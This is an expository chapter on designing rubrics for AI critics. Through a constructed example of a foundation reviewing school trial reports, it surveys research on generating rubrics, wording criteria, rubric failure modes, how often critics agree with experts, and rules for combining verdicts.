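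### Inferring criteria from preferences

The foundation may already have years of decisions on file. If the reviewer preferred one draft to another, or accepted one report and rejected a similar one, the difference between them is a clue to her criteria. *OpenRubrics* (2025) describes a way to infer criteria from such pairs on a large scale. A model receives a task with a preferred and a rejected answer, and writes criteria that separate them. A filter then discards rubrics that don't reproduce the original preference. The researchers used the remaining rubrics to train one model to write new rubrics and another to judge with them.

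The filter removes criteria that fail to explain a preference, but a wrong explanation can pass. Suppose the reviewer accepted a report on a reading program that three schools had tried for eight weeks. The report concluded that pupils who used the program read faster at the end of the term, and added that nobody knew whether the gain would last. It has a more modest conclusion than the rejected tutoring report, but it is also two pages shorter and has a table of results for each school. A criterion about any of these differences would favour the report she accepted, so it would pass the filter even if it wasn't her reason.

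Accidental differences might cancel out over thousands of pairs, but consistent ones would not. If careful researchers also tend to include tables, the model will learn to reward tables. The staff can do better with a few pairs they make themselves. They replace only the conclusion of the tutoring report with "pupils who used the program scored higher on one test at these two schools", and the reviewer accepts it. When they restore the old conclusion and add a table, she rejects it. Her decision therefore depended on the conclusion, not the table.

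They then prepare two more versions, both with the line she had once hesitated over, "the program may help similar pupils elsewhere". Both versions say that nobody has tested this, one in the summary and the other on the last page. She accepts only the first. Her choice supports the staff's suspicion that reports give a false impression when their summaries leave out the limitations. It also gives them a third candidate criterion, that any limitation that changes the conclusion appears beside it in the summary. These comparisons took four verdicts from the reviewer and some careful editing by the staff.

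### How models write rubrics

Interviews and matched pairs are practical for one foundation with one kind of report, but they are too slow for a developer who wants a separate rubric for every question in a large training set. At ten minutes each, one expert would need about nine years of full-time work to write rubrics for 110,000 questions, so developers have models write the criteria.

In the simplest method, the model writes criteria from the task alone. A developer can also give it a good answer and a bad one to contrast, or a reference answer, as Gunjal and colleagues did. Or the model can explore the material first. To judge a change to a program, it might search the existing code and then write criteria for what a correct change has to do there, which developers call agentic rubrics. At the foundation, a model that read the trial's original plan could check whether the report had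 left out one of the planned tests without disclosing it, which no general rubric would name.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in a three-stage pipeline that produced rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following.

1. A model receives the question, an answer to it and a set of principles for good rubrics. The principles require, among other things, that each criterion check one thing and avoid vague words. The answer keeps the model from writing criteria so general that they would suit any question.
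2. Several models do this separately, because each has its own blind spots. A model then merges their lists, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts.
3. A model compares two of the highest-scoring answers, looks for qualities that the merged list doesn't cover, and adds criteria for them. "Is the code correct?" might gain a companion about how efficiently the code handles an unusual case.

The third stage exists because good answers had begun to meet every criterion, so their scores no longer differed. After this stage, even a strong model scored only about 0.6 on average. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the rubrics leave models room to improve. But a rubric can also be hard to satisfy because it includes criteria that nobody needs. If two excellent trial reports differed mainly in that one gave the cost per pupil, the third stage might add a criterion about costs, even if the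 reviewer didn't care about them. The principles call for 3 to 25 criteria, yet the finished rubrics for medicine and writing average more than 30.

Li and colleagues measured the value of each stage by training a model on the resulting rubrics. The trained model scored 60.9 on HealthBench with rubrics that one model wrote in a single step, and 66.2 with rubrics from the full pipeline. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria, so the generated rubrics must reward some of what physicians look for. This evidence is indirect, because training on an incomplete rubric can still improve a model.

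### The gap between model-written and human-written rubrics

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, and deliberately kept difficult pairs. Some tasks had unstated requirements. In other pairs, the worse answer looked better because it was longer, tidier or more confident, or faulty reasoning led to a reasonable conclusion. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

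Critics then picked the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric that they had written themselves, or with the human rubric. Guessing would be right about half the time. The results for four of the seven critics were:

| Critic | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
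| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven critics were more accurate with the human rubric than with their own, by between 22 and 28 percentage points. Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

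In one task, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so the critic accepted an answer that assumed 3% and rejected one that asked. The accepted answer claimed more than its information supported, which is close to the reviewer's complaint about the tutoring report, but the model's rubric had no criterion for this.

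Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. The researchers call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh, because the annotators kept their lists short and could easily have left out a sensible criterion. *Rubricon* (2026) avoids this problem on four benchmarks by scoring the same answers with both kinds of rubric and checking whether they rank the answers alike. The accuracy figures in the table avoid it too, because they depend on which answer wins and not on how anyone words the criteria.

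The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead critics, which is why some critics did worse than chance without a rubric. Newer models may also write better criteria than the models they tested. Still, the human rubrics helped critics a lot on the same pairs, even though the people who wrote them had not seen the answers. That supports having experts write the criteria first, at least for tasks short enough for an expert to foresee most of what can go wrong. This is harder for a trial report, which can mislead in many more ways.

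In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) seem at first to contradict this. They had five older models write criteria for four kinds of text, including chat replies, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers, and counted how many matched the criteria that human raters had used. When GPT-4o saw only a description of the task, between 80% and 100% of its criteria matched. For the other models, the share ranged from 33% to 100%. Showing the models a good and a bad output made Llama's criteria match the human ones more closely and GPT-4o's less closely.

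But the human criteria in these datasets are broad qualities such as coherence and fluency, which a model can name without knowing much about the task. Applying such criteria is harder than naming them. Siro and colleagues had several models score texts using criteria written by GPT-4o, and measured agreement with a statistic that is near 0 when the scores are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For dialogue, agreement on the different criteria ranged from 0.40 to 0.78. For biomedical summaries, it never rose above 0.20, even though the criteria, which included accuracy, coverage and use of terminology, were suitable for the task.

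Human criteria did not solve this problem. When the models used them to score biomedical summaries, the correlation with human scores was between −0.09 and 0.30, compared with about 0.8 for dialogue. The human rubrics in RubricBench probably helped more because they specified what a particular answer had to contain. *RubricRAG* (2026) also suggests this. It tested human-written rubrics at several levels of detail, and those written for a single question best distinguished good answers from poor ones.

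### Correcting a model's list

An expert can correct a model's list of criteria faster than she can write her own. Eight of the nine people who used EvalGen were pleasantly surprised by GPT-4's suggestions. Most of them deleted some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own. One participant said the suggestions cured writer's block.

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with an earlier system that chooses criteria without human help. On product descriptions for an online shop, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions and the automatic system's nine checks caught 49%, while both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical conversations, EvalGen used three checks instead of the automatic system's five but did not catch any more bad summaries. The researchers picked EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them had graded the outputs, so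 other users might gain less. The two systems also select their checks differently, which may explain part of the result.

A person editing a list of criteria can easily see what is wrong with them but may not notice what is missing. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses models to search for the gaps. One model writes a bad answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric. If the answer gets full marks and a second model confirms that it has a serious defect, a third model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a further check finds that the other criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

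Yang and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the city's name, while the repaired rubric also checked its location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, counting how often the better answer scored higher. Accuracy averaged 70.1% for rubrics written in one step, 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. When the researchers kept the loop but stopped telling the model to aim for answers that beat the rubric, accuracy fell to 72.8%, so that instruction accounts for much of the gain. We can't tell from these results how much of the gap in RubricBench such repairs would close, because the two studies used different pairs.

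The foundation could attack its own rubric in the same way. Its three candidate criteria cover causes, the range of schools, and limitations in the summary. A model might write a report on a trial that randomly assigned sixty pupils at two schools. The conclusion claims a gain only for schools like those two, and the summary says that the trial lasted six weeks. But sixteen pupils dropped out of the program partway through, and the report omits their test scores. The report meets all three criteria, although the pupils who dropped out may well have been those the program didn't help. The staff would add a criterion that the report must account for every pupil who started.

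A model could find that gap because missing pupils are a well-known fault. In Yang and colleagues' loop, a model also decides which defects are serious, so a fault that matters to the reviewer but not to the model would never lead to a repair. The staff could avoid this by having the reviewer judge the attacking reports herself. She would have to give a few more verdicts in each round, but she might find faults she had never thought to mention.

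## Wording criteria so that a model can check them

The foundation's staff have four candidate criteria, still in their original wording. Colleagues who sat through the reviewer's interview may understand a criterion that the AI critic misinterprets, because the critic has only the criterion and the report. It will return a verdict even if its interpretation differs from hers.

### Rules of wording

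Most advice on wording aims to leave the critic less to guess. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, gave six rules to the native speakers who wrote their rubrics on Egyptian and Iraqi dialects and customs. The first rule is that criteria should neither overlap nor leave gaps, which already covers the second and third. The other three are that each criterion must test one thing, contain every fact the critic needs, and require no outside search.

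When a criterion bundles two requirements and the work meets only one, a critic that must give a single verdict has no right answer. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much this matters on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They split each bundled criterion into separate criteria that shared its points equally, then had the same critic grade the same answers again. Suppose a criterion worth 6 points requires all three items in a list. For an answer with two of them, the split raises the score from 0 to 4. If the criterion requires only at least one of the three, the split lowers the same answer's score from 6 to 4.

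As this arithmetic predicts, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores in the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, depending on the critic and the model that answered, and splitting the "all" criteria raised them by 18.9. The ranking of six models stayed the same, so bundling matters more to the foundation, which needs to know whether a report is good enough, than to someone choosing between models. Dixit and Hosseini point out that bundling can also be deliberate, since an author who writes "at least one of" may mean exactly that.

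A critic should be able to judge each criterion from evidence in the work. It can check whether the report says who wrote the test, but it can only guess from the report's tone whether the researchers designed the test carefully. Adjectives such as "appropriate" and "thorough" cause a similar problem because each critic has to set its own threshold, and these may differ. The staff can keep such a word if they define it, for instance by adding that a limitation counts as specific if it names the schools, pupils or outcomes it affects.

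A rubric writer has to explain one boundary for a yes-or-no criterion and four for a five-point scale. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a critic's verdicts on 100 chatbot conversations with reference labels written by a language model. On factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, the critic matched the label 87% of the time. On four graded qualities, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, although it came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. It tended to choose the ends of the scale. The gap between factual accuracy and the other criteria may be due to the quality being judged as well as the format. Levels still suit a property that comes in degrees, provided the rubric writer describes what work at each level looks like.

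Faults usually need separate criteria, since a list of things to include can't catch what an answer wrongly adds. Abdoli and colleagues' experts wrote positive criteria before any model had answered, then read each answer and wrote penalties for its errors. One question was about the slang names for Iraq's 25,000- and 10,000-dinar notes, which come from the notes' red and green colours. One model missed both names, offered others that mean different sums, and wrongly traced the custom to inflation after 2003. It met none of the positive criteria, so it would have scored 0 without penalties. With them, it scored −26 out of a possible 37. The foundation can't afford to have an expert write penalties for each of thousands of reports, so its staff can only penalise faults they foresee.

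Finally, a criterion shouldn't depend on information the critic lacks. Abdoli and colleagues would replace "mentions the capital of Canada" with a criterion that names Ottawa. Any current model could fill in Ottawa itself, but not how long this reviewer expects a reading trial to last. If she expects twelve weeks, the criterion has to include the number.

### Eight ways a rubric can fail

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues sorted the faults of rubrics into eight "failure modes". Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, describe how the team derived them. The team worked in four rounds through 85 rubrics from five collections, two written by people and three by models. In the first round, three experts wrote free-form criticisms of each rubric. GPT-5.2 grouped these into candidate modes, which the experts revised. In later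 rounds, the experts labelled new rubrics with the current modes, noted faults that none of the modes covered, and criticised the definitions. They stopped when new rubrics no longer led to new modes or substantial changes.

The examples below come from Aich and colleagues, except the last, which is constructed.

| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | An evaluative word has no explanation | A summary earns all ten points for being clear and sufficiently detailed |
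| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements | One ten-point item requires a summary to be clear, accurate, concise and engaging |
| Ungrounded | The critic has nothing to check a fact against | The totals of thirty invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give them |
| Misaligned or rigid | The criterion tests the wrong thing, or demands too narrow a form of the right one | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
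| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task requires | The task is a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Hackable | Padding can earn a top score | A recommendation earns full marks for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | An essay earns points for clear writing, and again for being easy to understand |
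| Low signal | Good and bad work get nearly the same score | A trial report earns its points for naming the program and the schools |

The first three modes make verdicts inconsistent. The next two make the rubric measure something other than what the task calls for. The last three make the total less useful, even when the critic gets every verdict right.

Under the full definitions, two criteria aren't redundant just because one is a precondition for the other, as when a program has to compile before it can pass its tests. Independent annotators who applied the eight modes agreed on 87% of labels, with a kappa of 0.64, so even trained people often differ over whether a rubric has a particular fault. Aich and colleagues have since revised the list to nine modes by separating "misaligned" from "rigid", dropping "low signal", and adding a mode for weights that don't reflect the importance of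 the criteria.

Models find these faults less reliably than they apply criteria. Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for them in HealthBench Professional. Individual models called 11.4% to 29.6% of the criteria non-atomic. Kappa between pairs of models, averaged for each mode, was only 0.08 to 0.30, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 when models from the same group judged whether answers met the criteria. A majority of the five found a missing criterion in 89.1% of the conversations. This fits Sadler's point that any list is a sample, but a model asked to find omissions can nearly always think of one.

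To test whether faults in rubrics can be detected, Aich and colleagues damaged 60 sound rubrics in eight ways and showed Claude Opus 4.8 both the damaged and the original versions. It gave the right answer 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier identified the planted fault in 75% of the damaged rubrics, using measurements such as how many criteria a simulated panel of experts considered essential. However, the classifier relied on the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, and a designer with one flawed rubric has no sound original.

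The modes are therefore most useful as a checklist for people. The foundation's first candidate criterion allows a causal claim if the trial assigned pupils randomly "or ruled out other explanations in some other way". A staff member who checks it against the list will see that "some other way" is ungrounded, because the critic can't tell from it which explanations need ruling out or what would rule them out.

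### Damaging the work to test the rubric

A rubric's author can also keep the criteria fixed and change the work being graded. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this with answers from HealthBench and WildBench, another benchmark that uses rubrics. They reversed the meaning of some sentences, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant ones, and tracked how the scores changed as they altered more of each answer.

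Reversing sentences clearly lowered scores, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. These slopes show that the critic was responding to what the sentences meant, but not what share of the original score the answers lost. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. Sharma and colleagues often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before scores fell by a quarter.

One likely reason is that rubrics mostly list what an answer should contain, and a padded answer still contains it. Adding a length criterion may not fix this. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot conversations, the critic caught 70% of the responses labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. For the Arabic rubrics, by contrast, experts wrote a penalty for each wrong or irrelevant addition they found. One model was the best at finding the correct dialect word but lost points for adding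 invented word histories and unrequested background.

The foundation can apply the same test to a single criterion. Suppose an accepted report says that the two groups of pupils had similar marks before the trial. A staff member changes "similar" to "very different" and runs the critic again. If a verdict that should depend on this sentence stays the same, the critic is probably checking only that the sentence is there, not what it means.

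### Running the critic

A well-worded criterion can still get different verdicts depending on how the software presents it. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure called RULERS to reduce this variation.

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist with scoring levels and rules about evidence. The software then locks the checklist, so that the critic applies the same version to every text.
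2. The critic marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites passages as evidence. Where possible, the software checks that the cited passages are really in the text.
3. A formula fitted to 200 texts that people had scored converts the results to the human scale.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using a form of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic, they compared RULERS with two simpler methods, among others:

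| Method | Student essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| A separate call for each quality | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Separate calls helped with the essays but did badly with the summaries, while RULERS, which collects all its checklist decisions in one reply, did best on both. Separate calls are a sensible protection against halo effects, but these results don't support them as a general rule. The results don't settle the matter either, because the methods differ in other ways and the researchers used older models throughout. Some of RULERS's advantage comes from the 200 scored texts. When the researchers gave the overall-score method the same texts, its agreement rose to 0.54 on essays and 0.37 on summaries, and the summary figure is within the margin of error of RULERS's.

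Quoted evidence makes a verdict easier to audit, because staff can check the passage the critic relied on instead of rereading the whole report. It is less clear whether quoting also makes the verdict more accurate. When Hong and colleagues removed quoting from RULERS, agreement fell by 0.02 to 0.05 on each of four datasets, but on three of them the drop was smaller than the statistical uncertainty in the new figure. A quotation can also be genuine but irrelevant, and if a report omits something, the critic has nothing to quote.

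Letting the critic abstain is useful when a report refers to an appendix that the critic doesn't have. Otherwise the critic must guess, and readers can't tell that guess from its other verdicts. The staff should count the abstentions for each criterion, since a criterion the critic often can't assess probably relies on something outside the report. Rao and Callison-Burch include an option to abstain in their software, but their comparison of settings didn't isolate its effect.

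They did measure the effects of option order and of using several critics, on 80 of the chatbot conversations. Some models favour whichever option comes first, so the software shuffles the options. Turning shuffling off lowered exact agreement with the labels by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 4.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The order of the criteria can matter too. When Hong and colleagues reversed or reworded a rubric, scores from methods that reread the rubric each time tended to shift more than those from RULERS.

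Letting the same model vote three or five times raised Gemini's agreement with the labels by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1. A panel of all three models matched 57.1% of the labels, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone. Voting can cancel random slips but can't correct a misreading that most voters share, and weaker models can outvote a better one. The choice of model mattered far more than any of these settings. GPT-5.4-nano alone matched 51.0% of the labels and Llama 19.4%. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setting only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Still, the foundation would probably do better to pay for a stronger critic than for several weak ones.

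### How often critics agree with experts

Raw agreement can make a useless critic look excellent. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports a check in which a critic agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. The critic had called every description faithful, so it missed all three that the researchers considered inaccurate. Its kappa works out at 0, because always answering yes would do equally well. Most trial reports probably give their sample size, so the foundation's critic could reach similarly high agreement on that criterion by answering yes every time without reading the reports.

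The other figure to look for is how often experts agree with one another, since a critic can hardly agree with them more often than that. HealthBench (2025) allows this comparison because its public data include physicians' own verdicts on whether answers met the criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, and its developers checked their critic, GPT-4.1, against physicians' agreement. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, reuses 52 of these cases to test other critics. On balanced F1, which gives "met" and "unmet" verdicts equal weight, the critics scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.728 against one another. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the critics covered roughly three quarters of the distance from guessing to the physicians' level.

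Agreement between physicians is not very high. When pairs of physicians judged 911 criteria for the Japanese version, they agreed on 75.6%, with a kappa of 0.512. Their scores for a whole case differed by an average of 0.235 on a scale where 1 is full marks. A critic that agrees with one physician three quarters of the time may therefore be as good as a second physician but still of little use for deciding whether a single answer passes.

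In law, *LexRubric* (2026) reports that a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with three legal experts on an average of 79.4% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.589. This is higher than the physicians' agreement with one another, but it doesn't show that the legal critic is better, because lawyers applying a legal rubric might agree with each other much more often than physicians do.

How closely critics match people depends on the kind of criterion, even when the critics, people and answers stay the same. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five critics and three people scored the same answers to questions about culture using three rubrics. On the rubric for how well an answer did the task, the correlation between critics and people was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between one person and another. On the other two rubrics, which were more subjective, it was only 58% and 66% of the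 correlation between people, which was itself imperfect.

Abdoli and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Arabic study, in which five critics graded 302 answers that experts had already graded. GPT-5.4 was closest to the experts, with an average difference of 10.2 percentage points, and Grok 4.3 was furthest away at 13.0. All five were less accurate on questions about culture than on questions about language. GPT-5.4's average difference was 12.2 points on culture and 8.2 on language. Each penalty described an error that the expert had already found in that answer, so the critic only had to confirm it, but four of the five were still too lenient overall.

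The researchers attribute the cultural gap to implicit criteria, which call for a native speaker's judgement. A critic can look for a specific word that an explicit criterion might require, such as the one for the red banknote, but it has no list to check against when an implicit criterion requires phrasing that sounds natural to an Iraqi. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared types of question, not types of criterion, and the rubrics for cultural questions also contain explicit criteria. The researchers list a comparison of individual criteria as future work. Heavier penalties on cultural questions could also widen the score differences.

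Only one expert graded each answer, so we also don't know how much the experts would have differed, though there are signs that they would have differed a lot. The Iraqi experts recorded words or customs attributed to the wrong community about 117 times as often per answer as the Egyptian experts did, but recorded invented facts only 1.7 times as often. Abdoli and colleagues suspect that the Egyptian experts were more lenient about errors that are a matter of judgement. If so, part of the critics' apparent error on cultural questions may come from how strict the expert grading each answer was.

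In the Thai study *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 bar-exam answers. All 29 agreed where the marking rules prescribed the grade. Where the rules didn't specify how to value an answer's reasoning, the examiners split between two defensible readings, and 22 of the models came close to the reading that two of the three examiners shared. Choosing a critic for its agreement with a panel would therefore tend to select the majority's reading, but the foundation wants the reading of one reviewer, who may be in the minority.

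### What narrower wording costs

The Thai result suggests that more prescriptive criteria would reduce disagreement. If critics differ over whether a report "takes its limitations seriously", the staff can require it to name at least three limitations. Two critics will then nearly always agree, because they only have to count. But the count is only a sign of seriousness, since researchers who copy a standard paragraph from their last report often list several limitations, just as researchers who think hard about them do.

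Reviewers of rubrics sometimes openly give up coverage for criteria that are easier to check. For a safety audit in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), two physicians reviewed the HealthBench criteria for 200 cases and kept only criteria with a medically meaningful boundary between pass and fail. They discarded criteria about style, such as conciseness, and eight cases had no criteria left. That was reasonable for an audit of dangerous advice, but the remaining criteria would be an incomplete measure of good medical communication, however well critics agreed on them.

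Fixing one fault in a criterion can introduce another. Adding a number to a subjective criterion may make it rigid, if good work can fall short of the number, or hackable, if bad work can reach it. In HealthBench Professional, a majority of Dixit and Hosseini's five models classified 55.9% of the physicians' criteria as misaligned or rigid, and only 16.4% as subjective. These figures are uncertain because the models agreed poorly on individual criteria, and a physician may have good reasons for a requirement that a model classifies as too strict. If the figures are roughly right, though, experts who write for an automatic critic may already be more likely to make criteria too narrow than too vague.

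An experiment by Aich and colleagues suggests that the loss can be large. They planted different faults in criteria, and simulated experts' ratings of how essential the criteria were fell most when surface signs such as keywords, headings or length replaced the original criteria. To fix a criterion that only counts items, they propose adding a condition that each item must meet. For example, a rubric for study tips could give a point for each tip that differs from the others and comes with a concrete example of how to use it. This makes padding harder, but the critic again has to judge what counts as different and concrete.

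Whether to narrow a criterion to a checkable sign depends on how often that sign appears without the property it is meant to indicate. The staff lose little by checking only that a report gives its sample size, because that number almost always tells readers how large the trial was. But a report that mentions a limitation may well ignore it in the conclusion, as the tutoring report did.

### Five criteria for the foundation

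The foundation receives reports on many kinds of trial, so its staff want criteria that fit all of them. They notice that two of their candidate criteria, about keen volunteers and missing pupils, concern rival explanations that would account for the gain even if the program had taught nobody anything. The claim about secondary schools in general also has a rival, since the program might work only in schools like the two in the trial. The staff therefore replace the candidates with five more general criteria, each with a yes-or-no verdict.

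| Criterion (constructed) | Verdict on the tutoring report |
|---|---|
| C1. The report answers the question it set out to answer | Met: it says whether the program improves learning |
| C2. The report gives the sample size and an uncertainty interval for the main result | Met: it gives sixty pupils in each group, and a gain of 4 points with an interval from 1 to 7 |
| C3. The report names a rival explanation for the result | Met: it says that some pupils may have had private lessons |
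| C4. The report gives the result of a test that could have favoured the most threatening rival explanation | Unmet |
| C5. The report states limitations of the trial | Met: it says that the trial was brief |

C2 breaks the rule of one requirement per criterion. The staff combine its two parts on purpose, because the reviewer has no use for a sample size without an interval, the range of gains that fits the data reasonably well. C3 is nearly a precondition for C4, but the two aren't redundant, because a report can name a rival without testing it. C5 is weaker than the staff's earlier idea that important limitations should appear beside the conclusion in the summary. They dropped the placement requirement because many reports have no summary, so C5 now requires only that the limitations be present.

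C4 is the hardest of the five to check. To apply it to the tutoring report, the critic has to do four things:

1. It has to think of rival explanations that the report may not mention. This report never says who decided which pupils would use the program.
2. It has to decide which rival is the most threatening. Here that is probably the pupils' keenness, which could easily produce a gap of four points, and not the private lessons that the report mentions.
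3. It has to find a test of that rival, which may be a single line in a table, or establish that the report contains none.
4. It has to judge whether the test could have come out in the rival's favour. A comparison of pupils' marks from the previous term could have, because the program's users might already have been four points ahead. A survey showing that users enjoyed the program could not, because keen pupils would probably have enjoyed it whether or not it taught them anything.

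If the critic got each step right nine times out of ten, with independent errors, it would get all four right only about two thirds of the time. The first two steps also depend on knowing how school trials go wrong, and "most threatening" is the kind of adjective discouraged by the rules.

C4 is nevertheless the closest to what the reviewer meant when she said that the conclusion outruns the evidence. A result supports a conclusion to the extent that it would probably have been different if the conclusion were false, and C4 requires a result that would have been different in this way. The tutoring report meets the other four criteria even though it has no result of this kind.

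The staff could make C4 easier to check by requiring both groups' marks from before the trial. Critics would agree on whether a report included them, and the tutoring report would still fail. But a careful trial that assigned a thousand pupils at random might also fail, even though it didn't need earlier marks. And the report missing sixteen pupils' scores could pass, since the pupils who dropped out may have had the same earlier marks as everyone else. The most threatening rival explanation differs from trial to trial, and the narrower criterion would test for only one.

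So they keep the broad wording and add instructions. The critic receives a list of common rival explanations in school trials, including keen volunteers, pupils who drop out, extra hours of study and tests written by the seller. A note says that others may matter more. The critic must name the most threatening rival, quote the passage that reports the test, and state what result would have favoured the rival. If the test is in an appendix that the critic doesn't have, it must answer "cannot assess". These instructions don't guarantee a correct verdict, but they let staff see which of the four steps went wrong.

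Before blaming the critic for errors on C4, the staff should also check how often two people agree on it. The reviewer and an experienced colleague could each apply it to the same forty reports without discussing them. If they differ on ten, the critic will probably differ from the reviewer on at least as many. The staff can look at the ten reports on which the two people differed to see whether they chose different rivals or disagreed about what counts as a test.

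## Combining the verdicts into a decision

The tutoring report meets four of the foundation's five criteria, so it scores 0.80 if each criterion counts for a fifth. It scored 0.63 under the staff's first, cruder rubric. The new criteria capture the reviewer's objection better, but the report she rejected now scores higher, because C4, the only criterion that expresses her objection, contributes only 0.2 to the score. The staff need a combination rule that reflects how much a missing test matters to her, since rewording the criteria won't fix this.

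### Four combination rules

Most rubrics combine the verdicts in a weighted sum, so any merit can make up for any fault, at a rate that the weights set.

A conjunctive rule passes a work only if it reaches a set level on every criterion. This rules out trade-offs, so the tutoring report would fail however good the rest of it was. A disjunctive rule passes a work that reaches the set level on any one criterion, whatever its faults elsewhere. That would be a strange way to approve trial reports, but a funder might use it to pick out unusual ideas for a closer look.

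A gated rule requires works to meet one or more particular criteria, then applies another rule, usually a weighted sum, to those that do. Strength on other criteria can't make up for failing a required one, but the remaining criteria still trade off against one another.

Gates and disjunctive rules are easy to confuse. Sadler illustrates a disjunctive rule with an assessor who won't give the top grade without outstanding performance on one particular criterion, even if performance on all the others is high. But this is a gate, because it makes outstanding performance on that criterion necessary for the top grade, whereas a disjunctive rule would make it sufficient.

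A critic's mistakes also affect the rules differently. If the critic gets each verdict right 90% of the time, with independent errors, a conjunctive rule with five criteria would pass only 59% of the reports that meet all five, and a disjunctive rule would pass 41% of those that meet none. A weighted sum is less sensitive to errors, because one wrong verdict changes an equally weighted score by 0.2 and errors in opposite directions cancel.

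### Sadler's objections to adding

Adding scores assumes that equal steps on a scale are worth the same, so that going from 2 to 4 on a ten-point scale improves the work as much as going from 8 to 10. Sadler points out that this is hard to achieve or even test. The foundation's yes-or-no criteria have only one step each, so only their weights have to be chosen. Adding scores from critics that rate each quality from 1 to 5 still depends on the assumption.

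Sadler's second objection is that a sum lets strength on some criteria make up for any weakness on others. A middling total can come from moderate work throughout or from a mixture of excellent and terrible work. An assessor may think an essay so outstanding in one respect that its other faults hardly matter, but she can't act on that judgment if the grade is a sum. Summing also gives essays that barely address the task credit for good presentation, which he says misleads the student. At the foundation, a report that answered the wrong question would fail only C1 and could still score 0.80.

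Sums also bunch works in the middle of the scale. Five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria can produce 32 patterns of verdicts, of which 20 score 0.4 or 0.6 and only one scores 1. One critic might find that a report meets C1, C2 and C3, and another that it meets C3, C4 and C5. They disagree on four of the five criteria, yet both give the report 0.6. Sadler thinks this explains some of the apparent agreement between assessors, so the foundation shouldn't judge its critics by how well their totals match.

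Finally, when scores are summed, the value of meeting one criterion does not depend on the others. In practice it can, which Sadler calls an interaction. Six criteria have 15 possible interactions between pairs and 42 among larger groups. The foundation's rubric has at least one that matters. A narrow uncertainty interval (C2) is useful in a report that has tested its main rival explanation (C4). Without that test, the interval may only make a misleading result look more precise. An additive rule gives C2 the same credit in both cases.

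The staff could add a term to the formula, such as a bonus for meeting C2 and C4 together. Sadler doubts that more elaborate rules would be practical, because an expert may respond to so many interactions among criteria. His doubt is less convincing for a short list of yes-or-no criteria. With five criteria, the reviewer could look at all 32 patterns of verdicts in an afternoon and say which should pass, though with 20 there would be more than a million. Even with 32, she might refuse to decide from the pattern alone, because a verdict of "unmet" leaves out how badly the report missed the criterion.

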